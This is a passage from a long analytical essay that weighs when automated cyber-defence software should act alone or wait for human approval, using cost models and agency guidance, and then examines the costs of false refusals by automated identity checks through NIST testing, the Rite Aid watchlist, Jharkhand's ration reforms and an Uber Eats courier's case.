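The strongest reply is partial containment, in which the software immediately takes a small step to limit the damage while a person decides on the larger one. In the payment example, it could hold the payments to the three suppliers and let the rest go out. An example with invented numbers shows the appeal. Suppose one in four alerts like this one is real fraud, and the thief would take £200,000 at 4:00. Disabling an innocent manager's account costs £20,000 in late payments, while holding three genuine payments for an hour costs £500. Suppose also that the reviewer always judges correctly but has a 20% chance of not answering in time.

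| Response at 3:20 | Average cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Disable the account immediately | 0.75 × £20,000 = £15,000 |
| Do nothing until the reviewer answers | 0.25 × 0.2 × £200,000 = £10,000 |
| Hold the three payments until she answers | 0.75 × £500 = £375 |

The hold is clearly the better choice because it prevents nearly all the harm while causing very little. Some incidents can't be handled with such a limited step. If an intruder is copying a customer database, the software may have to cut the connection completely, which could take down a service that customers are using.

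In giving these replies, supporters also concede that if the software holds the payments before anyone has looked, people have approved only the rule in advance, not the specific action. Supporters can accept this as long as the first step is minor. But the more they rely on preapproved steps, the less they disagree with people who would decide action by action.

Another option is to prevent the dangerous action. The Eurasia Review essay argues for systems that refuse unauthorised requests by default, before investigators have identified a threat. For example, a payment system could require a second employee to confirm any change of bank details. The thief would then be stuck at 3:20 however long the reviewer took, and a person would still make the consequential decision.

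### Advice is not a test result

The six agencies' agreement is a good reason to take their guidance seriously, especially as they probably know about incidents that never became public. But the guidance is a judgement about what to do under uncertainty. The agencies don't report a trial in which organisations with human approval suffered less harm than those without it. They also say that current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents nearly impossible, which is a reason for caution about agents but doesn't show that human approvers would do better.

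*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) estimates the effect of human review using a model, not data from real analysts. When analysts can review only 12% of alerts, analysts and software together catch 97.1% of attacks and act on 12.6% of harmless events. When analysts review every alert, they act on only 0.7% of harmless events but catch 88.5% of attacks. Detection falls because the software alone catches 98.4% of attacks and the model assumes that analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review (0.984 × 0.90, or about 88.5%).

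Suppose those rates apply to 10,000 events, of which ten are attacks. Moving from minimal to full review would prevent about 1,190 false actions but miss roughly one more attack. That is an excellent trade if the false actions are lockouts and the missed attack is a hijacked mailbox, but possibly a terrible one if the missed attack is ransomware. The result depends on what is assumed about the analysts, and there is little research to support any assumption. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few empirical studies examine how the design of confidence signals affects analysts' decisions, particularly when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

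The official view may also change. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports a June warning from the leaders of the Five Eyes agencies that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which co-wrote the May guidance, expects AI and agentic defence to eventually become the best answer to automated attacks, but thinks defensive programmes need to mature first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

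Organisations can collect some evidence themselves in the meantime. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos recommends reviewing an autonomous system's decisions especially closely during its first 90 to 180 days. If staff also recorded their own decision on each alert before seeing the software's, they could compare the two once they knew which alerts were real.

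## The case for deciding action by action

Supporters of human approval often accept that software may take a small first step, such as holding three suspicious payments, while a person decides what to do next. The third view applies the same idea to all security work. An organisation lists the actions its software could take and decides which ones the software may take alone, based mainly on how many people and systems each action affects and how easily someone can undo it.

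### Permission for actions, not products

On this view, it makes little sense for a company to trust or distrust a security product as a whole. The same product might end a login session by itself but have to ask before disconnecting a server. A company that pays its staff through its own payroll system might adopt a policy like this:

| Action | Whom it affects | How to undo it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
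| End a clerk's login session | One person | She logs in again | Software |
| Disable her account | One person | The help desk restores it | An analyst by day, software at night |
| Disconnect the payroll server | Every employee | Staff reconnect it and rerun unfinished jobs | The on-call manager |
| Delete her mailbox | One person | Staff restore a backup, if there is one | An analyst |

The risk of permanent harm is enough to require a person's approval, and so is an effect on many people. Deleting a mailbox affects one person but may be permanent, while disconnecting the payroll server is easier to reverse but stops everyone's pay. The time of day matters too, because a request for approval may go unanswered at night.

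*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a cheat sheet for security managers, sorts actions into five classes: reading data, making changes that the AI can undo, sending messages outside the team, spending money and deleting things. Managers then give each class one of five levels of autonomy. They can sometimes justify a higher level by changing the action, for instance by having the AI disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them. The cheat sheet also recommends an expiry date for each permission. If the person responsible doesn't renew it, the AI has to go back to asking for approval before it acts.

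Five classes are too few to settle every case. Disabling an account is classed as a reversible change whether the account belongs to a payroll clerk or to the only administrator who could re-enable it. An organisation therefore needs to consider the target as well as the type of action.

### Constraints on defenders

On 21 September 2026, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published a framework for judging these risks. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, begins with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

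Martin (2026) summarises the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tool either works or doesn't, and automated systems do well with such clear signals, which defenders often lack. If a quiet month follows a firewall change, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the connection that staff use to work from home. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that, although they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone", some board members would otherwise see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

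In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that attackers have constraints too. They need to stay hidden, and an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence could get them arrested. That risk probably restrains criminals within reach of the police more than state-backed hackers. But Krell largely agrees with Chismon about defenders. He wants organisations to preapprove classes of low-risk, reversible actions, with a known owner for each system and a tested way to reverse each change. Anything with broad or uncertain effects would still need human approval.

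Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. Martin noted in September that attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. By November, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to many incidents involving AI attack tools, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Chismon's prediction therefore looks somewhat stronger, although those incidents don't show how much of the growth in attacks comes from constraints on defenders.

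### Five factors

Martin lists the factors in Chismon's framework as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape, whom Global Security Mag also quotes, lists potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. These seem to be the same five factors under different names.

To apply these factors to a new firewall rule that blocks an outside address, a company would probably look at how many systems the rule covers, how much it changes on each, how essential those systems are, how confidently staff can predict the result and how quickly they could remove the rule. The rule would do well on every factor if it covered only one test machine, but might not if it applied to the company's main internet connection.

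The lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person rather than changing a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Chismon suggests starting with jobs such as summarising threat intelligence, and he does not think organisations can rely on agentic defence yet. A company that followed his advice today would therefore automate little of its containment work.

All five factors, as Martin lists them, seem to describe the harm an action could do. None clearly measures the harm of waiting, which is the main worry of people who want to remove approval. An organisation could use the framework to find its safest actions and still have no way to decide about a risky but urgent one.

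### Proving that an action is low-risk

Chismon also says researchers need to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are in fact low-risk. Suppose software proposes closing a network port, one of the numbered channels through which programs connect to a server, because the logs show no traffic on it for 90 days. The change looks low-risk because it affects one server and takes seconds to reverse. But the company's accountants use that port once a year to file its tax return, and if the software closes it on the day of the deadline, the return could be late.

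ITPro reports two research questions that bear on cases like this. The first is whether AI could prove from traffic logs that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. Logs record only past connections, so 90 days of them would miss the accountants' yearly filing. The second is whether AI could take a program apart and identify every network call it could make, which might reveal the filing even if no log did.

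No method can do this for every possible program, according to Rice's theorem in computer science. A cautious analysis can list every call a program might make, including some it never will, but if the list is long, closing almost any port will look dangerous.

A good track record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If software has closed 300 ports without causing an outage, the true outage rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% risk would produce no outages in 300 attempts about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If an outage costs $2 million, a 1% risk costs an average of $20,000 per port closed.

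### Cyber Shield

The NCSC is also planning automated defence on a national scale through Cyber Shield, a project first announced in April 2026. It would use "red" agents to find weaknesses in computer systems and "blue" agents to defend them, without necessarily needing a person to intervene. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that the agents would work within limits set by system owners, government bodies or regulators. The NCSC plans to test the technology with government and critical industries first. By November, according to the trade body techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, Cyber Shield was a five-year programme in which the NCSC provides the core platform and data while companies build the defensive tools.

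One of the planned functions would automatically block known malicious web domains across the country. A block takes seconds to undo whether it covers one company or the whole country, but a mistaken national block could cut off a hospital booking service for everyone at once. A national block should therefore require stronger evidence than the same block at a single company.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledges that the project faces significant delivery challenges. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would prevent defence at true machine speed. Legacy technology makes up around 28% of the estate, according to a government plan that techUK cites. Old systems make deciding action by action particularly difficult because staff often don't know what depends on them, so can't predict what an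 action will break. Adjej also worries about the cost, and that agents will amplify existing weaknesses if their data and governance are poor.

Other doubts concern priorities. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, a company that tests clients' defences, says organisations usually fail at basics such as strong passwords and correct configuration, not against sophisticated AI attacks. The NCSC's annual review partly supports him, finding that most successful attacks still use known flaws, weak credentials or deception of staff. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks what would happen to the weaknesses the agents find. Finding more of them faster doesn't help much if nobody fixes them.

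### When acting at once is cheaper

Ranking actions by risk still doesn't settle when the system should act and when it should ask a person first. One way to decide is to compare the average cost of containing a threat immediately with the average cost of having someone review the alert first. The comparison needs seven quantities, shown here with invented values for a laptop and a production server (one that runs a live service).

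| Symbol | Meaning | Laptop | Production server |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the alert is real | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *C* | Cost of a false containment | $200 | $2 million |
| *L* | Loss from waiting for review, if the alert is real | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| *m* | Chance that the reviewer rejects a real alert | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *D* | Further damage if the reviewer rejects a real alert | $50,000 | $3 million |
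| *w* | Chance that the reviewer approves a false alert | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *r* | Cost of the review | $30 | $30 |

If the software acts at once, it makes a costly mistake only when the alert is false. The average cost is (1 − *p*)*C*.

If it asks first, the company pays *r* for the review. When the alert is real, the company loses *L* while it waits, and with probability *m* the reviewer wrongly rejects the alert and the company loses *D* as well. When the alert is false, with probability *w* the reviewer wrongly approves the containment and the company loses *C*. The average cost of asking is therefore *r* + *p*(*L* + *mD*) + (1 − *p*)*wC*.

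Acting at once is cheaper when its average cost is lower than the cost of asking. Moving the two terms that contain *C* to the same side gives:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)*C* < *p*(*L* + *mD*) + *r*

The left side is the cost of the false containments that a reviewer would have prevented. The right side is the cost of the delay, the reviewer's mistaken rejections and the review itself. The calculation assumes that immediate containment stops a real attack completely. It leaves out the disruption from containing a machine that really is compromised, because the company bears most of that cost either way.

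For the laptop, the left side is 0.4 × 0.7 × $200 = $56. The right side is 0.6 × ($5,000 + 0.1 × $50,000) + $30 = $6,030. The software should isolate the laptop immediately.

For the server, the left side is 0.4 × 0.7 × $2 million = $560,000, while the right side is 0.6 × ($200,000 + 0.1 × $3 million) + $30, or about $300,000. The software should ask a person. The two alerts are equally likely to be real, so a single confidence threshold for the whole system would get one of them wrong.

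Solving for *p* gives the probability at which the answer changes:

*p* = ((1 − *w*)*C* − *r*) / ((1 − *w*)*C* + *L* + *mD*)

This is about 1.1% for the laptop and 74% for the server.

With the other values unchanged, asking the reviewer about the server stops being worthwhile if the reviewer approves more than about 62% of false alerts or rejects more than about 24% of real ones. People who want approval for serious actions therefore need evidence that reviewers do better than that.

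### Grave and urgent

The actions that most seem to need a person are often the most urgent. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour. The policy paper *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* describes an even more urgent case, in which an electricity grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent failures from spreading.

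This is a strong objection to a policy that considers only reach and reversibility. The cost comparison handles it better because *L* measures urgency directly. If waiting for a review of the server alert cost more than about $633,000, immediate isolation would be cheaper even at *p* = 0.6. An intruder copying the whole customer database might well do that much damage. In that case, people who decide action by action should accept automatic isolation, even though it is drastic.

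Some of them may still hesitate, with reason, because averages don't show whether a company could survive its worst loss. A small company might survive ten losses of $200,000 over several years but go bankrupt after a single loss of $2 million. It could reasonably pay more on average to make a catastrophic mistake less likely. This argument can support either side, because an attack that nobody stops can also bankrupt the company.

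Temporary containment often avoids the choice. Suppose a false isolation of the server costs $250,000 an hour and usually lasts eight hours, which gives the $2 million in the example. The software could isolate the server for 15 minutes while a reviewer looks at the alert, at a cost of $62,500 if the alert is false. If those 15 minutes prevent all of the loss from waiting, the average costs are:

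| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Isolate the server until staff restore it | $800,000 |
| Leave it running during the review | About $540,000 |
| Isolate it for 15 minutes during the review | About $445,000 |

The short isolation is better than leaving the server running if more than about 24% of such alerts are real, but it requires someone to answer within 15 minutes. The company needs to decide beforehand whether the server stays isolated if nobody answers or comes back online, perhaps with the intruder still inside.

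In the substation case, there is no time for any of this. Grids already disconnect faulty lines automatically, using settings that engineers chose in advance, and a similar approach could work for cyberattacks. But a protective relay measures a physical quantity such as current, while detecting a hack usually takes more inference, so a false disconnection seems more likely.

Roth's own answer is to give attackers less to reach by removing services, features and long-lived passwords that an organisation can't justify keeping. That means fewer urgent decisions, but it doesn't help with those that remain.

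### Three thousand laptops

The cost comparison favours isolating a laptop even when only 1.1% of alerts are real. At that rate, the software would isolate about 91 healthy laptops for every infected one. Each mistake costs only $200 if mistakes are rare and unrelated, but software often makes many at once.

Suppose an update to the detection software makes it flag a common video-calling program as malware, and all 3,000 of a company's laptops have the program. The software evaluates each alert separately and isolates every laptop. Multiplying the cost of isolating one laptop by 3,000 gives $600,000, but the true cost would probably be higher. A salesperson who is offline can ask a colleague to take her calls, but not if all her colleagues are offline too. If the help desk can restore 60 laptops an hour, the last employee gets hers back after 50 hours of work.

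The usual reply is to cap the number of automatic actions. If the software can isolate only 25 laptops an hour without a person's approval, and someone responds within the hour, the mistake costs about $5,000. The company could also set separate caps for each department, or bar the software from isolating two servers that back each other up.

A cap does the most harm in a large attack. If ransomware reaches 300 laptops in an hour, a cap of 25 leaves 275 waiting for a person. At $5,000 each, the delay costs about $1.4 million. An attacker who knows about the cap might also use it up with 25 false alarms before the real attack.

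For that reason, when the system reaches the cap, it should immediately call in a person with authority to approve the rest as a group. Twenty-five alerts within minutes suggest either a serious attack or a faulty detector, and an analyst who sees that they all involve the same video-calling program can probably tell which it is. The decision also now covers hundreds or thousands of laptops at once, so the harm from a mistake seems closer to that of a mistake with the server than with a single laptop.

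Staff also need a way to stop the software altogether. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* summarises the NCSC's interim advice, which says organisations should be able to halt AI agents immediately. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx adds that someone must be able to do this "without a meeting". Stopping the software prevents further isolations but doesn't reconnect the laptops it has already isolated, so the company also needs a tested way to reverse many actions at once.

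Tracking how often people undo the AI's actions over several months can catch mistakes too infrequent to reach an hourly cap. The cheat sheet for security managers suggests reconsidering a permission after a set number of reversals, such as two in a quarter. Two may be too few for software that isolates hundreds of laptops, so a company might prefer a percentage.

### What an undo button leaves behind

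Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects, whether on the tenant locked out on a January night or on a machine. Reconnecting a factory's furnace controller may take one click, but the metal in the furnace could have hardened while the controller was offline. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack, especially in hospitals, public services and systems that control physical equipment.

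This objection particularly weakens the case for temporary containment. The 15-minute isolation looked cheap because its cost rose steadily with time. If even a brief disconnection corrupts the server's orders and staff need eight hours to repair them, a false isolation costs about $2 million however soon it ends. At *p* = 0.6, the short isolation would add $800,000 to the average cost of false alarms and save $120,000 by avoiding delay.

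The best reply is to count everything that happens before and after the reversal as part of *C*. An action is then easy to reverse only if people can recover from its effects; being able to undo it in the software is not enough. An organisation would have to ask the people who run the furnace or the ward what a short interruption does, since the security team may not know. It should also rehearse the reversal, because the software may have disabled the account of the only person allowed to undo the action.

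A time limit still helps where harm grows with time, because it keeps staff from forgetting a block that is no longer needed. *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, a post by the vendor Fastly, recommends giving each temporary web-filtering rule an owner and a review date. A review date is safer than automatic expiry when the underlying flaw may still be there, but it works only if the owner does the review.

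### How sure is 60%?

The cost comparison also needs a reliable value for *p*. The detection software is the obvious source, but its probabilities may be miscalibrated. If the software is well calibrated, about 60% of the alerts it rates at 60% are real. Suppose it rates server alerts at 90% when only 60% are real. At 0.9, immediate isolation appears cheaper, with $140,000 on the left side of the inequality and about $450,000 on the right. At the true rate of 0.6, immediate isolation costs the company about $260,000 more per alert than asking would.

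The same overconfidence doesn't change the decision about the laptop, because immediate isolation is cheaper at any probability above 1.1%. Errors in *p* therefore matter most for expensive actions. This supports the cheat sheet's advice to require approval for actions with wide effects or no quick undo, however confident the AI appears. However, requiring approval means people will sometimes delay an urgent action that the software had judged correctly.

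An organisation can also estimate *p* from its own records. If 120 of the last 200 alerts of a certain type were real, the true rate is probably between 53% and 67%, below the server's 74% threshold. But the organisation may have seen only ten such alerts on its production servers. If six were real, the plausible range is about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to decide whether to act or ask. Organisations tend to have the least data about their most important systems because they have few such systems.

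Better evidence can help more than a better estimate. In November, the NCSC recommended planting tripwires in places where no legitimate user would go, according to Infosecurity Magazine. For example, a company could leave the password to a fake administrator account in a file on the server. If someone uses that password, the chance of a real intrusion might be 95%, and immediate isolation would be cheaper, at $70,000 against $475,000. The company would still have to keep its own security testers, backup software and curious employees from triggering the tripwire.

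## How often automated identity checks fail, and who pays

A refusal at a door or login is in effect an alert about a possible impostor. Most of these alerts are false, because impostors make very few of the attempts to get in.

### One hundred refusals a day

Suppose authorized people try to enter a large office 20,000 times a day, and its face matcher has a false non-match rate of 0.5%. The matcher wrongly refuses about 100 of those attempts. If two impostors also try the doors each day and the matcher stops both, two of its roughly 102 refusals are correct. Its precision, the share of refusals that are correct, is therefore about 2%, even though it accepts 99.5% of attempts by authorized people.

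Precision is low here because only about 1 in 10,000 people who try to enter is an impostor. Even a much better matcher can't fully make up for this low base rate.

| False non-match rate | Genuine entries refused per day | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 10 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 50% |

The matcher is still useful if it wrongly refuses 0.5% of legitimate people. To find one impostor, a guard would have to check about 10,000 arrivals, but only 51 of the people the matcher refuses. About 98% of those refused are legitimate, so a refusal is a good reason to check someone again but not to accuse them.

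The error rate also doesn't show who the 100 people are. If 10,000 employees enter twice a day and the errors are spread evenly, the door refuses each of them about once in 100 working days. But errors tend to affect the same people repeatedly, because a bad enrolment photo causes the same trouble every morning. If 50 employees have such poor photos that half of their attempts fail, the door refuses each of them about once a day and, at the same overall error rate of 0.5%, refuses everyone else about once in 200 working days.

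### Good photographs and bad ones

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition, trying developers' algorithms on large sets of stored photographs. One test compares visa application photos with pictures taken at the border, and another compares pairs of border pictures. According to the vendor ROC (2025), which was publicising its own results, NIST compares false non-match rates with each algorithm set to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, meaning that it wrongly accepts one in a million pairs of photos of different people. At that setting, the leading algorithms wrongly reject well under 1% of genuine pairs when the images are good.

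Face recognition results depend on the images. In the March 2026 update, ROC's new algorithm had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on police mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photos, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. It came 14th when the face in the visa photo was turned at least 45 degrees away from the camera.

Vendors usually advertise rankings and improvements, from which a buyer can't work out how many people the system will refuse. IDEMIA Public Security, for example, claims in a release on the trade site asmag that it ranked first in a NIST search of 12 million identities and has cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since 2025. At an office door with 20,000 checks a day, a 40% cut would prevent 400 wrongful refusals a day if the error rate fell from 5% to 3%, but only 40 if it fell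 from 0.5% to 0.3%.

NIST's tests also start with existing photographs. A door camera first has to capture a usable one, perhaps of someone walking past a bright window while looking at her phone, and a courier may have to take a selfie in the rain at night. NIST does test some kiosk images, which are probably closer to these conditions than visa photos are. But an office should treat NIST's error rates as roughly the best it can hope for, and measure its own rate by testing the system on its staff.

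Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In 2019, NIST found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False matches were generally more common among women, children and the elderly, and many algorithms produced more of them for people of African and East Asian origin. False non-match rates varied much less, often by less than a factor of three. Some newer algorithms have smaller gaps, and IDEMIA claims to be in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives, so a careful buyer can partly avoid the problem.

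A high false match rate for one group makes it easier for a thief to use the badge of someone who resembles him. It also causes more innocent people from that group to be stopped when cameras check for banned visitors.

NIST also writes the rules that US government agencies follow when people log in to their online services. It published the final version of the volume on authentication, *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, in July 2025. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that an earlier draft tightened the required false match rate for biometrics from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The tighter rate is still a hundred times looser than the setting in the visa tests, but it seems reasonable where an impostor also needs the victim's phone or badge. At that rate, if two impostors a day relied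 on a chance resemblance, one would succeed about every 14 years. This calculation doesn't cover impostors who choose victims they resemble or forge a face.

The guidelines also changed how organisations choose their level of security. Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4* explains that organisations should now assess the risks of each online service separately, starting by listing the groups the service affects, including people outside the organisation. An agency that did this properly would have to consider how a lockout could harm a benefits claimant, even if it did no harm to the agency.

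### Ten thousand faces

Even a tiny false match rate adds up when a camera compares each visitor with a whole list of banned people. With 10,000 people on the list and a false match rate of one in a million, an innocent visitor has about a 1% chance of matching someone.

If 20,000 innocent people pass the camera each day, the system produces about 200 false alerts. If it also correctly flags two banned people, about 1% of its alerts are correct. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, the chance of a false alert is about 9.5% per visit. A member of that group who visited every week would trigger a false alert about five times a year.

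This arithmetic assumes that every record on the list is equally likely to cause a false match. But a few bad photographs can cause a large share of false matches, as the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid found.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops until 2020 to find people it suspected of shoplifting and other crimes. When a camera matched a customer to the company's watchlist, staff received an alert on their phones. For most people on the list, Rite Aid instructed staff to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

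The FTC (2023), the American consumer protection agency, alleged in a December 2023 complaint that thousands of these alerts were wrong. Many of the watchlist photos were blurry or badly lit, partly because thefts often happened at night, when the cameras worked worst. One photo that staff in the Bronx added in May 2020 had produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the system's alerts in that period. More than 99% of that photo's alerts came from shops in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Another entry set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops.

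Rite Aid staff were supposed to decide whether each match was right, but they had little information to judge by. Alerts generally didn't show the software's confidence score. Staff were told to check a match by calling out the person's name, but most entries on the list had no name. In one case, staff called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched to a photo that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

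Nobody knows Rite Aid's error rate, because staff left about two thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome between December 2019 and July 2020. The recorded outcomes may not be typical, since an employee who has just embarrassed a customer has more reason to report a bad match than one who ignored the alert. But the system flagged the same person in stores as far apart as New York and Los Angeles at about the same time, which is strong evidence that many alerts were false.

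Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* reports that the company described its use of the technology as a pilot in a limited number of shops and said it had stopped the pilot before the FTC began investigating. The FTC describes it as a programme in hundreds of shops that ran from at least 2012.

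Customers had almost no recourse. Rite Aid didn't tell them about the cameras and instructed employees not to, so someone wrongly accused of theft had little chance of learning that a bad photo was the cause. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) came more than three years after the company had stopped using the cameras. It bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years and requires it to delete the images. If Rite Aid later uses another automated biometric system, it must notify in writing anyone it adds to the system or acts against, and handle complaints.

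A false match can do far more harm when the police act on it. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. The true number is probably higher, since the police don't always disclose that they used the software.

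### Rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how stricter identity checks affect a whole population comes from India. Its public food programme sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local ration shops. Some shopkeepers steal part of the grain. In the state of Jharkhand, the government tried to stop this by requiring customers to prove their identity with Aadhaar, a national ID number linked to fingerprints and other biometrics.

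*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on the switch to the biometric check. Of 132 administrative areas, 87 started using the check early, while the other 45 kept the old system until May 2017. Because the order was random, differences between the two groups in early 2017 were probably due to the check.

The fingerprint check on its own didn't reduce theft. It made rations harder to collect, and some people lost them, particularly the most vulnerable. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a critique by Drèze and colleagues, uses the study's own figures to explain why theft didn't fall. About 20% of the grain was going missing in areas without the check, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake, so impostors were a small part of the problem. Shopkeepers often took a cut of genuine customers' rations,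 and a fingerprint reader can't detect that because it doesn't measure how much grain a customer receives.

In July 2017, the state began using the digital sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If the records showed a shopkeeper should have grain left over, the state deducted that amount from his next delivery. It also counted leftovers from previous months, which many shopkeepers had already sold. In the areas that had started early, deliveries fell by about 38% on average. In the first month, an extra 1.6 million people there, or 13% of those entitled to rations, received nothing. After complaints from customers and shopkeepers, the state dropped the policy within four months, but brought it back in August 2018.

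Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point during the reforms, probably mostly because the state cut deliveries rather than because fingerprint readers rejected people. They also conclude that corruption fell. Because the state cut deliveries everywhere at once, that conclusion rests on comparing the months before and after, not on the randomised experiment. Drèze and his colleagues say the improvement largely disappeared within three months, and that the state was mainly recovering grain that shopkeepers had stolen earlier. Muralidharan and colleagues think the policy could have cut theft without hurting recipients if the state had ignored old stocks. That is plausible, but the state didn't try it in 2017. The evidence that the check alone hurt people without reducing theft is considerably stronger.

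Drèze and his colleagues also give an example of a check removing an informal remedy. Suppose a fingerprint reader can't recognise an elderly widow's worn fingerprints. Under the first version of the policy, the shopkeeper might give her the rice anyway, because he lost nothing by it. Once the state deducts unrecorded sales from his deliveries, he would lose 20 kilograms of grain a month by doing so, so she goes without food even though the reader is as accurate as before.

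Some households couldn't appeal because they didn't know what had happened. In 2017, the state cancelled ration cards that weren't linked to Aadhaar, calling them fake, without telling the people who held them. The study found that most of the cards belonged to real households, and that households with unlinked cards tended to be poorer and less educated. Drèze and his colleagues cite the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who they say died that September after prolonged hunger.

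### "Continued mismatches"

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The app sometimes asked couriers for a selfie and compared it with their photo on file. Uber introduced the check to meet British licensing requirements, and couriers who fail it can't get work, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*. Without the check, a courier could lend his account to someone Uber has never vetted.

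Manjang, who is Black, repeatedly had trouble with the check. In 2021, Uber removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" in his photos, according to his lawyers, Bates Wells. He filed a race discrimination claim that October. *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reports that an employment tribunal judge refused Uber's request to throw out the claim after a hearing in May 2022, and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. Uber settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, 29 months after he filed.

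By then, Uber had reinstated him and he was working for it again, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. His union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, paid for the case, as the commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* explains. A courier without such backing would have found it hard to keep a claim going for more than two years, especially after losing his income.

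The case was settled before a final hearing scheduled for November 2024, so the tribunal never tested whether the software was biased, as BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) notes. One courier's experience also can't show how often the check fails. It is unclear whether the decision was fully automated. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that Uber says its checks include "robust human review", but if people did review Manjang's photos, he was still locked out.

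### Trying another way in

People who favour automation can fairly reply that these cases compare software with perfection. Receptionists turn away genuine visitors and wave in confident strangers. Employees forget passwords and lose badges. Shops without face recognition still have guards who follow customers because of how they look. It is more useful to compare whole systems by the mistakes that remain after people have had a chance to correct them.

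On that measure, automation can do much better than its error rate on the first attempt suggests. If the office door's 100 false refusals are random, a second attempt resolves nearly all of them, leaving about one refusal every two days. But if 50 of them fall on the employees with poor photos, about 25 people still can't get in after a second try. Asking them to keep trying is also a poor solution. Manjang's union said the number of selfies Uber demanded from him amounted to racial harassment.

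A different kind of check works better as a fallback, because a bad photo doesn't affect it. Suppose the camera refuses 100 employees a day, and 95 of them get in with a badge and PIN instead. At five minutes each, reception spends 25 minutes a day on the remaining five, compared with more than eight hours for all 100.

The drawback is that an impostor can use the second route too, by failing the face check on purpose. With three guesses at a four-digit PIN, a thief holding a stolen badge has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in, three times his chance with a face matcher set to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. If he has watched the owner type her PIN, he will get in every time. The site is therefore only as secure as its weakest route, whether that is a PIN or a receptionist who lets people in out of sympathy.

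Drèze and his colleagues, who criticise the Jharkhand scheme, recommend smart cards, which could record each sale at the ration shop without depending on a fingerprint. They object to a particular automated check that often failed the people who most needed rations, and they don't ask for more human judgement in its place. Their criticism supports choosing a better check but leaves open whether a person should approve each decision.

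### Who pays for a mistake

The harm a person can expect from an identity check depends on how often she faces it, how often it is wrong about her and how much each mistake harms her. An accuracy test measures only how often the check is wrong.

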